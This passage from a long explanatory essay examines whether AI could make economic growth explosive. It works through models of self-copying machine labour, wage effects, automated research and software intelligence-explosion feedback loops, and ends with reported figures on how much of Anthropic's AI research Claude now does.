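Companies would start to use such machines well before the machines made growth fast. On the US figures above, a machine that could fully replace a worker, and lasted as long as other capital, would be worth building if it cost up to about $640,000. Trammell and Korinek point out that as long as wages keep rising, they will eventually exceed the cost of any machine that can do the same work, even if the machine never gets cheaper.

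### A workforce that copies itself in a year

Now suppose that the machine workers, together with their factories, mines and power plants, can produce a complete copy of themselves in a year, after replacing everything that wears out. Growth then depends on how much of this net output people reinvest:

| Share reinvested | Growth rate | Doubling time | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 year | 1,024 times |
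| 50% | 50% | 1.7 years | 58 times |
| 20% | 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 times |
| 10% | 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 times |

The top two rows pass the 30% threshold for explosive growth, but in every row growth is exactly as fast in the tenth year as in the first. Copying workers can make growth far faster than today, but copying alone doesn't keep it accelerating.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates a copying time of a year from the US government's input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost.) The tables show how much steel, electricity and machinery it takes to make more steel, electricity and machinery. Combined with data on each industry's equipment and how quickly it wears out, they can be used to calculate the fastest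 rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself. Binder's series of posts *The AI Industrial Explosion* sets out the calculation, which assumes full automation but otherwise keeps today's production methods. The accompanying table converts the growth rates from the series into doubling times, and each row adds a complication to the one above.

| Assumption | Plants run as they do now | Plants run around the clock |
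|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy need more capital | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Construction and delivery take time | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The cost of the robots affects growth less than one might expect. Binder assumes a $30,000 robot that replaces labour worth $30 an hour. Working almost without a break, it would pay for itself in six weeks. But it couldn't build a copy of itself in that time, because the copy also needs its share of factories and power plants, which make up most of the capital. Binder writes that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing "would not impact the growth rate significantly". This is an overstatement, since the doubling time in the same series rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years.

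Today's production methods may also be poorly suited to an economy with cheap labour. For decades, American manufacturers saved labour by using more equipment. As a result, the economy's maximum rate of self-reproduction has more than halved since 1947. If robots made labour cheap again, some older methods would be better. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that these and other changes could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months, but many of the adjustments are rough.

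These estimates are more informative than an abstract growth model because they follow actual supply chains. But they describe only what is physically possible for industry, and people may not choose to do it. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy all the extra goods. Others replied that an arms race might lead countries to reinvest, and Binder also expects competition to keep reinvestment high. This political claim is plausible, but the tables can't support it. Binder measures physical output rather than converting it into GDP, because the prices of mass-produced goods would collapse. A yearly doubling of machinery and materials is therefore not the same as 100% growth in GWP.

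### Why growth would speed up and then level off

Today's economy makes a lot of consumer goods and services but few machine tools and hardly any robots, so only a small part of it is set up to copy itself. As that part became a larger share of the total, the growth rate would rise for a while and then level off, as it does between Hanson's growth modes.

Suppose the existing economy is worth 1,000 units and grows at 2% a year, while a new machine sector worth 10 units doubles every year. The whole economy grows by 3% in the first year. After five years annual growth is 24%, and after ten it is 90%, although the machines copy themselves no faster than they did at the start.

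*The AI Industrial Explosion* models this changeover industry by industry while holding consumption at its present level. Electricity is the slowest essential industry to expand, because it is already large and power plants need a lot of capital.

| Electricity output | Plants run as they do now | Plants run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | after 4.3 years | after 2.4 years |
| Reaches four times today's | after 6.2 years | after 3.8 years |
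| Reaches eight times today's | after 7.7 years | after 4.9 years |

In the first case, successive doublings take 4.3, 1.9 and 1.5 years. The doubling time falls towards its steady value and levels off there. If new plants take half a year to build and people save half of output, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even with plants running around the clock.

Robot production would have to grow enormously. In Binder's model, there are about 20 million robots after four years and hundreds of millions after eight. According to *How fast could robot production scale up*, by the research group Epoch AI, robot production now doubles about every three years on average. The supply of high-precision gears limits humanoid robot production to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output. Epoch AI expects this limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand, but Binder's figures for the early years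 still look optimistic.

### What it would take for growth to keep accelerating

Growth keeps accelerating after the changeover if machines also get better at making machines. If the economy in the example above reinvests half its output and each machine's productivity rises by 2% a year, annual growth rises from 50% to 61% over a decade, so growth is again double-exponential. Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions about preferences, even if people saved less as they got richer, saving wouldn't fall fast enough to stop the acceleration.

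Without technical progress, even steady growth requires that no important input is fixed. If land and other natural resources earn 5% of income, a thousandfold increase in machines lowers output per machine by 29%, so growth would fade, though very slowly. If technology kept improving, growth would settle at 20 times the rate of technical progress, so progress of 1% a year would sustain 20% growth. In an economy where capital earns a third of income, the same progress would sustain growth of about 1.5%.

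Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production raises growth more reliably than automating research does. A copied factory is as productive as the original, so growth doesn't depend on anyone finding new ideas. Automating research alone might raise growth even more, or only modestly, depending on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Their conclusion is about the effects of automation, and automating all physical production may well be harder to achieve than automating research.

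### Hanson's model of machine intelligence

One of the earliest models of this kind, in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, also gives a steady growth rate, but for a different reason. It divides inputs into labour, ordinary computers and other capital. At first, computers only help human workers. Once machine intelligences are cheap enough, they also do human jobs, and their number can grow as fast as investors want.

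Hanson gives labour an exponent of 0.25, computers 0.02 and other capital 0.5. These add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only 71%. He chose such strongly diminishing returns to keep the estimate conservative and to rule out ever-accelerating growth. Population grows by 1.5% a year, general technology improves by 1%, and the price of computers halves every two years, which is a fall of about 34.7% a year when compounded continuously. Before machine intelligence, growth is

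(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3%

and the economy doubles every 16 years. Afterwards, computers take over labour's exponent, which gives

(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45%

and a doubling time of 18 months. If some jobs remain exclusively human and keep an exponent of 0.05, the economy doubles every 27 months.

Almost all of this increase comes from the falling price of computers. If the price stopped falling, the second formula would give only 4.3%. Hanson's result therefore shows that replacing labour with something whose price is falling quickly makes the whole economy grow quickly, even if returns diminish. It is weak evidence about the effect of copying workers when technology is fixed.

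Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with experience of production. Lowering the human exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 the model no longer had a steady growth rate. Such models are very sensitive to small changes in their parameters when production improves technology and better technology raises production.

### What happens to wages

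Automation can raise wages for a long time and then lower them, even if output never falls. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, analyse this by dividing all work into tasks. In their model, people can do every task and machines can do a growing share.

An example economy has one unit of human labour and enough machines to do four times as much work. Every task is essential, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, a low value that makes more of one task a poor replacement for another. The wage is what one more unit of human labour would add to output.

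| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 20% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 98% |
| 50% | 3.2 | 2.6 | 80% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 42% |
| 80% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |
| 100% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |

At first, people concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do. Those tasks limit output, so an extra worker is valuable. Once machines can do 80% of the tasks, labour is no longer scarce, so an extra person is worth as much as an extra machine and the wage falls to that level.

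The outcome depends on how fast automation advances relative to investment. If machines could still do only 80% of tasks but their stock grew from 4 units to 99, the wage would rise from 1 to 18.5. If they could do every task, the same investment would raise output to 100, but the wage would stay at 1 and labour's share would fall to 1%. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, full automation within five to twenty years makes growth about ten times faster than in their business-as-usual case, but wages collapse as full automation approaches.

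Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, argues that once machines can do all human work, no employer will pay a person more than the cost of the computing power needed to do the same job. Wages don't fall to zero, because computing power remains useful for other things. But output grows in line with the stock of computing power while the number of people stays the same, so labour's share of income tends towards zero.

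This seems to contradict the principle of comparative advantage, according to which people and machines should each specialise in what they do relatively best. Restrepo replies that specialisation can't last in work that growth depends on. If only people produced energy, for example, and their number was fixed, energy would become ever scarcer as the rest of the economy grew. It would then be profitable to use machines to produce energy too. People might keep other work, such as crafts or hospitality, to themselves, but the cost of automating it would still cap their pay. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that labour could keep a lasting share of income if machines never mastered some essential physical task.

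Restrepo finds that average wages end up higher than before such AI existed, whereas Korinek and Suh emphasise the collapse in wages. The two results are compatible because the final wage in the table is far below its peak but no lower than it was before automation.

Wages could rise or fall from there. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have the same skills as everyone else, wages return to their old level once investment has provided enough equipment for the larger workforce. If their skills differ, people gain from working alongside them, and total wages rise. In one such model, from *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), a 10% increase in the stock of AI raises output by about 1.4% and wages by 0.35%, so labour's share of output falls.

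Better robots can also make people worse off by drawing investment away from the equipment that people use. In Trammell and Korinek's example, wages rise only if human workers' productivity improves fast enough to compensate. If capital earns 40% of income in the part of the economy that employs people, human productivity must grow at least two-thirds as fast as robot productivity. Wages are even more likely to fall if land is scarce. In Hanson's model, wages eventually fall about as fast as computer prices. At that rate they would drop by 97% in ten years, possibly to less than people need to live on.

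Fast growth with a constant labour share is possible in theory. Suppose machines can build more machines without human help, but making consumer goods still takes people, who earn 60% of the income from it. If the stock of machines grows by 50% a year, consumption grows by 20% and labour's share of it stays at 60%. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it depends on a very particular production function. If machines could replace people slightly more easily, labour's share would fall towards zero.

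Low wages need not mean low incomes. Hanson notes that if people as a group keep a constant fraction of all capital, their average income can grow as fast as the economy. But those who own machines would have much higher incomes than those who have only their labour to sell.

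## What if machines also did the research?

Copying machine workers can make growth fast, but growth keeps accelerating only if technology improves as well. If machines can also do research, they can take the place of people in Kremer's loop. Output pays for machine researchers, their discoveries raise output, and the extra output pays for more machine researchers.

The condition that explained why acceleration stopped also determines when it could restart. Growth accelerates if λ/(1 − φ), the lasting percentage gain in technology from 1% more research effort, is larger than the share of income that goes to fixed inputs. With the modern estimates of λ = 1 and φ = −2, the ratio is one third, well below the roughly 60% of income that human labour earns today. Labour's share falls as machines take over more work, and acceleration begins once human labour, land and all other fixed inputs together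 earn less than a third of income.

### More researchers against harder ideas

Growth could accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, because better technology raises output, which pays for more machine researchers. With φ at −2, each doubling of technology means it takes eight times as much research to keep technology improving at the same percentage rate.

When technology doubles, each researcher becomes only an eighth as productive, so research effort must rise eightfold to keep technology improving at the same rate. If fixed inputs earn 10% of income, doubling technology eventually raises output, and with it research effort, 1,024-fold. That is 128 times the required increase, so technology improves 128 times as fast. If fixed inputs earn 25%, research effort rises 16-fold and technology improves twice as fast. If they earn 60%, research effort rises only 3.2-fold and technology improves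 at 40% of its earlier rate.

Even the most pessimistic estimates wouldn't rule out acceleration. For corn and soybeans, φ may be as low as −6. If φ were that low across the whole economy, growth would still accelerate once fixed inputs earned less than a seventh of income.

Passing the threshold doesn't make growth explosive straight away. With φ at −2, the scale exponent B is 1 − 3f, where f is the fixed share. The table starts with an economy growing at 3% a year.

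| Fixed share (f) | B | Growth reaches 30% after | Size of the economy by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.1 | 300 years | 10 billion times |
| 20% | 0.4 | 75 years | 316 times |
| 10% | 0.7 | 43 years | 27 times |
| 0% | 1 | 30 years | 10 times |

The first row is mathematically possible but unrealistic, because other limits would surely stop an economy before it grew ten billion times larger. Explosive growth is plausible only if the fixed share falls well below a third. The times also depend on the starting growth rate. If copying machine workers had already raised growth to 10%, the 43 years in the third row would shrink to less than ten.

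### Automating some or all of research

The calculation above assumes that machines can do any amount of research without human help. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2017 paper by Aghion, Jones and Jones, also considers what happens if machines can do only part of it. In their model, research consists of many tasks, such as collecting data and running experiments, and people do each task until machines can. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, every task is essential.

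| What machines do | Elasticity between tasks | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed part of research | below 1 | unchanged, after a one-off gain |
| A growing part of research | below 1 | steady, but faster |
| A fixed part of research | exactly 1 | faster, with a singularity if the part is large enough |
| All production, while technology improves steadily | any | rises without limit, but output stays finite at every date |
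| All research | any | singularity if φ is above 0 |

In the first case, suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and machines take over half of all research tasks, so human researchers can concentrate on the other half. However many machines there are, effective research can't exceed four times its old level. With φ at −2, technology ends up at most 59% more advanced than it would otherwise have been, and then grows no faster than before.

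In the second case, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. A fixed number of researchers has fewer and fewer tasks to cover, which has the same effect as a growing number of researchers. With an elasticity of 0.5 and φ at 0.5, automating 0.5% of the remaining tasks each year keeps technology growing at 2% a year. This could prevent the slowdown that Jones expects when population stops growing, but only if machines multiply fast enough to do the newly automated tasks. In this model, they wouldn't if φ were −2, and growth would fade.

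In this version of the model, machines do all the research but people still produce all the goods. All the income from production therefore goes to a fixed input, so growth reaches a singularity only if λ/(1 − φ) is greater than 1, which requires φ to be above 0. The modern estimate of φ is far too low for that, so automating research alone would not produce a singularity.

When the elasticity is exactly 1, a singularity doesn't require full automation of either research or production. Let α be the share of capital, including machine workers, in producing goods, and β its share in research. If each 1% improvement in technology directly raises output by 1%, the condition for a singularity is

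β/(1 − α) > 1 − φ

With φ at −2, the left side has to be greater than 3:

| Capital's share in production (α) | Capital's share in research (β) | β/(1 − α) | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 0.67 | no |
| 40% | 100% | 1.67 | no |
| 67% | 100% | 3 | borderline |
| 75% | 75% | 3 | borderline |
| 90% | 40% | 4 | yes |
| 90% | 90% | 9 | yes |

The first row is roughly today's economy. The third row repeats the one-third threshold, since fixed inputs earn what capital doesn't. In the fourth row, people do the same share of the work in research as in production, and that share has to fall further, to a quarter.

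The table also shows, as Trammell and Korinek conclude, that automating research alone isn't enough, while automating most of production might be. But the fifth row depends on the elasticity being 1. If human research tasks were essential, they would limit technological progress however productive the factories were.

These results treat φ as a constant, but it could change once machines do the research. Research productivity may be declining because people have to learn more and more before they can contribute anything new. A machine that could absorb far more knowledge than a person might avoid this problem. Productivity may also be declining because people make the easiest discoveries first. As Aghion and colleagues put it, AI might fix a problem with the fishermen without changing what is in the pond. If the main problem is that the remaining discoveries are harder, estimates of φ from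 human research are a reasonable guide to research by machines. Otherwise, they are too pessimistic.

Automating only part of research could also slow growth by making the rest less profitable. Aghion and colleagues describe a model where each innovation has a step that machines can do and a later step that needs people. New products replace old ones, so the faster machines complete the first step, the sooner each product becomes obsolete. In the extreme case, the reward for the human step falls to zero, people stop doing it and growth fades. This is a good objection to partial automation when private profit funds research. It is weaker if governments pay for the human step, and it no longer applies if machines can do both steps.

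### A return to the old feedback?

Davidson argued in 2021 that advanced AI would restore the feedback that the demographic transition had broken, because more output would again bring more workers. He uses the same argument to answer the objection that forecasts of explosive growth assume "this time is different". He accepts that they assume research on AI will eventually achieve far more than the average research of the past century, but says the underlying process would be old, since the workforce has grown with output for most of history.

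The comparison with the past depends on evidence that the population loop caused the earlier acceleration, and that evidence is mixed. Davidson's other argument does not depend on ancient history. He takes models that economists designed to explain the steady growth of the past century and changes one assumption, so that capital can replace labour. Many of them then predict explosive growth, even with φ at −2. The last row of the table above is one of his examples, with natural resources as the only fixed input. This second argument is stronger, but it depends entirely on AI becoming capable enough to replace labour.

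Davidson's rough requirement is AI that greatly speeds up the automation of a very wide range of tasks in production, in research and in putting new technologies to use. He doesn't think it would have to replace people perfectly. AI that could do any job a person can do remotely would probably be enough, he thinks, because it could quickly develop the necessary robots.

His probabilities are a past forecast, from June 2021. He gave explosive growth this century a chance of more than 10%. To get this, he multiplied a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time by a chance of more than a third that growth would then become explosive. An appendix gives less cautious estimates for growth in world output per person:

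| Outcome by 2100 | Davidson's estimate in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Above 30% a year for more than ten years | about 30% |
| Above 5% a year for more than twenty years, but never explosive | about 8% |
| Average of 1.5% to 5% a year | about 25% |
| Average below 1.5% a year | about 40% |

Davidson wrote that on another day his estimate for explosive growth might have been as low as 15% or as high as 60%. Progress in AI since 2021 mainly affects the first factor in his calculation, whether the technology will arrive in time. We have learned much less from it about the second, because no economy has yet had a workforce that could multiply in this way.

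### Several kinds of research at once

The models so far have a single level of technology, but AI research has several parts that reinforce one another. Better chips can run more AI researchers, who can then improve both chips and software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this as a network in which progress in one research sector makes the others more productive.

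The network has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, AI workers improve software and hardware, which increases the effective number of AI workers. In the economic loop, AI workers raise output, which pays for more chips and more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns to research. Checking this condition requires only labour's share of income, the returns to research in each sector, and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector.

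Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a short article about the paper, that it would be enough for AI to take over 13% of human tasks in every sector, a surprisingly low threshold for explosive growth.

A simplified calculation shows how the threshold can be so low. The effective AI workforce counts better chips and software as additional AI workers. If it grows by 10% and AI does 13% of the work, effective labour rises by 1.3% in every sector. The next table shows the effects of that 1.3% increase across the economy. The values used for λ/(1 − φ) are 5 for chips and one third for the economy as a whole, in line with Bloom and colleagues, and a round figure of 1 for software.

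| Where the extra labour goes | What it leads to | Further growth in the AI workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware research | better chips | 6.5% |
| Software research | more efficient AI | 1.3% |
| Production | more output, which buys more chips | 1.3% |
| All other research | better technology, so more output and more chips | 0.7% |
| Total | | 9.8% |

The first 10% increase leads to another of 9.8%. With slightly more automation, each increase would be larger than the one before. These illustrative figures give the same threshold as the paper's own calibration.

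Because each round feeds the next, growth rises steeply as automation nears the threshold. Davidson and colleagues find that automating 8% of tasks would double the economy's steady growth rate, and automating 13% would make growth explosive.

### What the 13% depends on

Two-thirds of the total in the table comes from hardware research. According to the article, automating a task in hardware research moves the economy about ten times as far towards explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods; in the simplified calculation, the factor is five. If λ/(1 − φ) were 1 for chips instead of 5, the threshold would rise from 13% to 28%. If chips and software were both as hard to improve as technology in general, the threshold would be 45%.

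The estimate for chips draws on about half a century of data. But it measures the number of transistors on a chip, which is not quite the same as useful computing power for AI. Chips are also among the most successful technologies in history, and engineers can't keep shrinking transistors forever. Past returns to chip research could therefore be a poor guide to future returns, especially if the research effort grew many times larger.

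The estimate for the whole economy is also disputed, because Fort and colleagues found no general fall in patents per dollar of research. But the threshold depends much less on this estimate. Raising λ/(1 − φ) from one third to 1 would lower the threshold only from 13% to about 12%. Labour's share of income is the easiest input to observe, and plausible changes in it have little effect.

### A singularity within six years

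One of the paper's simulations reaches a singularity within six years, with AI doing all software research but only 5% of the tasks in other sectors.

This result depends mainly on software. In the simplified calculation, 5% automation in the other sectors provides only about a third of the feedback needed for explosive growth. Software research has to provide the rest, so its λ/(1 − φ) has to be greater than about 0.67. Growth therefore becomes explosive at a value of 1 but not at 0.5.

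The evidence on software is too weak to settle which side of that line is right. The article cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012. This measures progress, but calculating the returns to research also requires knowing how fast research effort grew, including the computing power that researchers used for experiments. If effort grew faster than the available figures suggest, the returns were lower. A little over a decade of data also can't show whether ideas for better software will become much harder to find later.

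The date depends on both the strength of the loops and how fast AI is improving at the start. The paper calibrates the simulation to recent trends. According to the article, the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, which means it has more than tripled every year. If the savings in training also applied to running AI, the effective AI workforce would be growing about tenfold a year.

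Those trends may not last. Chips improve far more slowly, so most of the growth in computing power must come from buying more of them. Spending on chips can't outgrow the rest of the economy for long unless the economy starts growing much faster. Davidson and colleagues also warn that a singularity could take many decades if the loops were only slightly stronger than necessary. The six-year figure is therefore less reliable than the claim that growth would accelerate, which is also uncertain.

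Another crucial assumption is that the elasticity between human and machine tasks is exactly 1. Davidson and colleagues take this from Joseph Zeira's 1998 model. Aghion and colleagues point out that, according to Zeira's model, two centuries of automation should have raised both the growth rate and capital's share of income. In the United States, both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. People may have invented new tasks as fast as machines took over old ones, but an elasticity below 1 could also explain the stability.

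A lower elasticity would change the six-year result. If it were 0.5, even an unlimited number of AI workers doing 5% of the tasks in production would be equivalent to only 11% more labour. Better software could then make AI far more capable without making output explode. Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks are important, but find that growth could still become explosive if AI kept taking over new tasks fast enough. For that to happen, the share of tasks outside software that AI does would have to keep rising well beyond 5%.

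## How does this differ from an intelligence explosion?

The six-year simulation gets most of its speed from AI that improves its own software, which is also how most people now picture an intelligence explosion. The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than the models of machine labour and started from a different premise. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) warns that it is "not the same thesis as a general economic or technological speedup". His example of such a speedup is Hanson's machine economy, which grows very fast although no machine in it is smarter than a person. The novelist Vernor Vinge made a similar distinction in *The coming technological singularity* (1993), writing that without superhuman minds we would get only "a glut of technical riches".

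### From Good's argument to the software loop

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, made the argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*.

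The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises alone, because each improvement could be smaller than the last. If a machine designs a successor that is 10 points better on some scale, and every later gain is half the one before, the total gain never exceeds 20 points. The missing assumption is that a rise in a designer's intelligence leads to an equal rise in the intelligence of the systems it can design. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, calls this the "proportionality thesis".

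Yudkowsky doubts that we can learn much about these returns from human history. People have never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves larger or faster brains, whereas an AI could use its own discoveries to get more computing power and better algorithms. This is a good reason to expect machine progress to differ from human progress, but we can't use it to estimate how large the returns will be.

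Modern versions of the argument make the returns measurable by replacing "intelligence" with the efficiency of software. They also need less to get started, because the AI only has to match human AI researchers, not surpass them. Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips and AI that can do all of its research. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones, who then find better algorithms. If A is the efficiency of the software, the effective number of researchers is proportional to A, and the idea production function gives

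growth rate of A = constant · A^(λ − (1 − φ))

Progress accelerates if the exponent is positive, which requires

r = λ/(1 − φ) > 1

In words, each doubling of all the research effort so far must more than double the efficiency of the software.

The whole economy can accelerate with much lower returns than the software loop needs, because r only has to exceed the fixed share of income. The software loop's output doesn't pay for more chips, so it needs higher returns, but it can keep going without anyone building anything.

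The next table shows how much depends on r when λ is 1 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes three months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8.5 months | 2,900 years | 4,500 years |
| 0.8 | 3.6 months | 14 months | 6.2 years |
| 1 | 3 months | 3 months | 2.5 years |
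| 1.2 | 2.7 months | 1.1 months | 1.6 years |
| 3.6 | 1.8 months | 1 day | 7.6 months |

The values 0.4, 1.2 and 3.6 are the low, central and high estimates from Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. At the low estimate progress almost stops, and at the high one there is an explosion within a year. Close to 1, however, the exact value matters less than one might expect from the word "explosion". At 0.8, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last, but the software still becomes a thousand times as efficient in about six years. At 1.2 progress accelerates, though a real loop would eventually slow down as the software approached the best efficiency that the chips allow.

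### Three loops and their odds

AI could lead to more or better AI by improving software, chip design or chip production. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a rough note from the Oxford research institute Forethought, considers all three. Its estimates assume that AI has already automated all the relevant work, and ignore regulation and other human obstacles.

| Loop | Estimate of r | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance together with the loops above |
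|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 1, possibly higher | 50% | – |
| Chip technology | about 4, less near physical limits | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | above 1 | 80% | 90% |

The evidence on software comes from a few fields where researchers could compare progress with effort. The estimates of r are 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for another class of problem-solving programs. They only measure the drop in computing power needed for the same result. Better software can also do new things, which would raise r, but researchers need computing power for experiments, which would lower r if the number of chips is fixed. Odds of 50% are fair given such limited data.

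For chip technology, Forethought starts from a historical r of about 5. Human thought accounts for perhaps 60% of the inputs to chip research, which reduces r to 3 when only the number of researchers grows. Better chips can also train more capable AI, which roughly doubles r. Forethought then lowers r to about 4 because the easiest improvements come first, and somewhat further because engineers are approaching the limits of current chips.

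Chip production is the machine-labour loop from earlier sections, applied to one product. Copying alone gives an r of about 1, and any improvement in the robots raises it unless raw materials run short.

When several loops run together, their r values add up, so two loops that would each fade alone can accelerate together. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one accelerates would be over 80% for the first two and over 95% for all three. Forethought gives lower odds because the loops could share weaknesses. For example, extra intelligence might be of little use in research, which would weaken every loop.

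The ranking is more convincing than the percentages. The feedback loops most likely to keep accelerating are also the slowest, because they involve the most construction.

### How many researchers can work at once?

In all these estimates, doubling the number of researchers is equally useful whether there are a thousand of them or a billion. Trammell (2026) argues that this is implausible in the Epoch AI report *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A second identical research team may only repeat the first team's discoveries. A λ below 1 allows for some of this duplication, but it still implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in any length of time. In Trammell's example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test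 improvements in sequence.

Trammell proposes that effective research effort equals the number of researchers available or the number who can usefully work at the same time, whichever is smaller. The second number depends on what he calls parallelization technology, such as a simulator that lets engineers test many factory layouts at once or software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

AI research has at least two limits of this kind. Each step in a training run has to wait for earlier steps, so more chips allow more runs side by side without making any single run faster. Researchers also have to divide up the work, learn from one another's results and combine them. Copies of an AI can share code and results easily, which might allow a large one-off jump in the size of useful teams. But copies tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken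 longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Whether the loop survives depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the number of researchers, the usual condition still holds.
- If it rises more slowly, but still fast enough to outrun the growing difficulty of research, there is still an explosion, only later.
- If it rises just fast enough for steady growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

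Suppose each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. Under the software equation, with r at 1.2, progress accelerates only if the number who can usefully work at once rises by at least about 78% with each doubling. With r at 3.6, a rise of about 21% is enough. A weak software loop is therefore much more vulnerable to this problem than a strong one.

Nobody knows how fast the ceiling would rise. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period, to find the point at which extra agents stop helping. He still expects automated research to lead to a technological explosion, so his argument is mainly a reason to distrust forecasts of when it will happen.

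Yudkowsky noticed a similar pattern among human scientists. Their number rose greatly, yet in his judgement the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. One possible explanation is that discoveries have to build on each other in sequence, which would limit AI researchers too. Yudkowsky thinks bureaucracy and other human failings are more likely causes, and machines needn't share them. His impression of the pace of science is hard to verify, and ideas getting harder to find would explain the pattern equally well.

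The ceiling also affects a machine-labour economy, but less severely. It doesn't stop anyone from copying factories, so growth could still be fast. Further acceleration would require research, but this would happen over years instead of months. That would leave more time to find better ways of organising the research.

### How much AI research does AI do now?

Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported in September that Claude models now lead about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development, by the company's own measure. The share was close to zero at the start of the year, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок*. Claude also collaborates with staff on about 90% of their work. By August, more than 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at the company at the same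 time.

AI is taking on some of the judgement in research as well as the routine work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that, in an internal test at difficult points in real research sessions, Claude's choice of what to do next was better than the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rates on a benchmark for reproducing published results rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

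It is harder to say how much faster research has become. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several measures. The last row of the table comes from Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), an account of Anthropic's August risk report.

| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Code per Anthropic engineer, 2024 to mid-2026 | about 8 times |
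| Productivity, by Anthropic researchers' own estimate | about 4 times |
| Productivity, by technical workers' own estimates in a wider survey | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Speed of Anthropic's AI research, by the company's estimate | less than 2 times |

These figures cover different people and months, but the increase is smallest for the measure closest to actual progress. Faster coding doesn't shorten an experiment that takes a week to run.

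Cunningham and colleagues use such figures to estimate whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more staff or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

(returns to research) × (extra research effort per point of AI capability) × (points of capability gained from better software) > 1

Epoch AI's index measures capability, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on it than Opus 4.7. Algorithms have improved about threefold a year and research effort has grown at the same rate, so the returns to research are about 1. The last quantity is about 6.5. For the product of the three quantities to reach 1, the middle one must be at least 1/6.5, which means that each extra point must make research about 15% more productive.

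Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of a Claude model from February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. If the fourfold gain in the table is right, productivity rose by 9% per point. A 15% rise per point would have required about a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

The conclusion is probably right, but the margin is uncertain. One estimate they cite has algorithms improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, which the loop would already have passed. But they consider the fourfold gain an overestimate. A gain of less than twofold, as in the last row, would be under 4.5% per point, below either threshold. An average over the whole period also hides recent changes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing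 power devoted to running AI coding tools had risen 100-fold in six months.

### Comparing the two accounts

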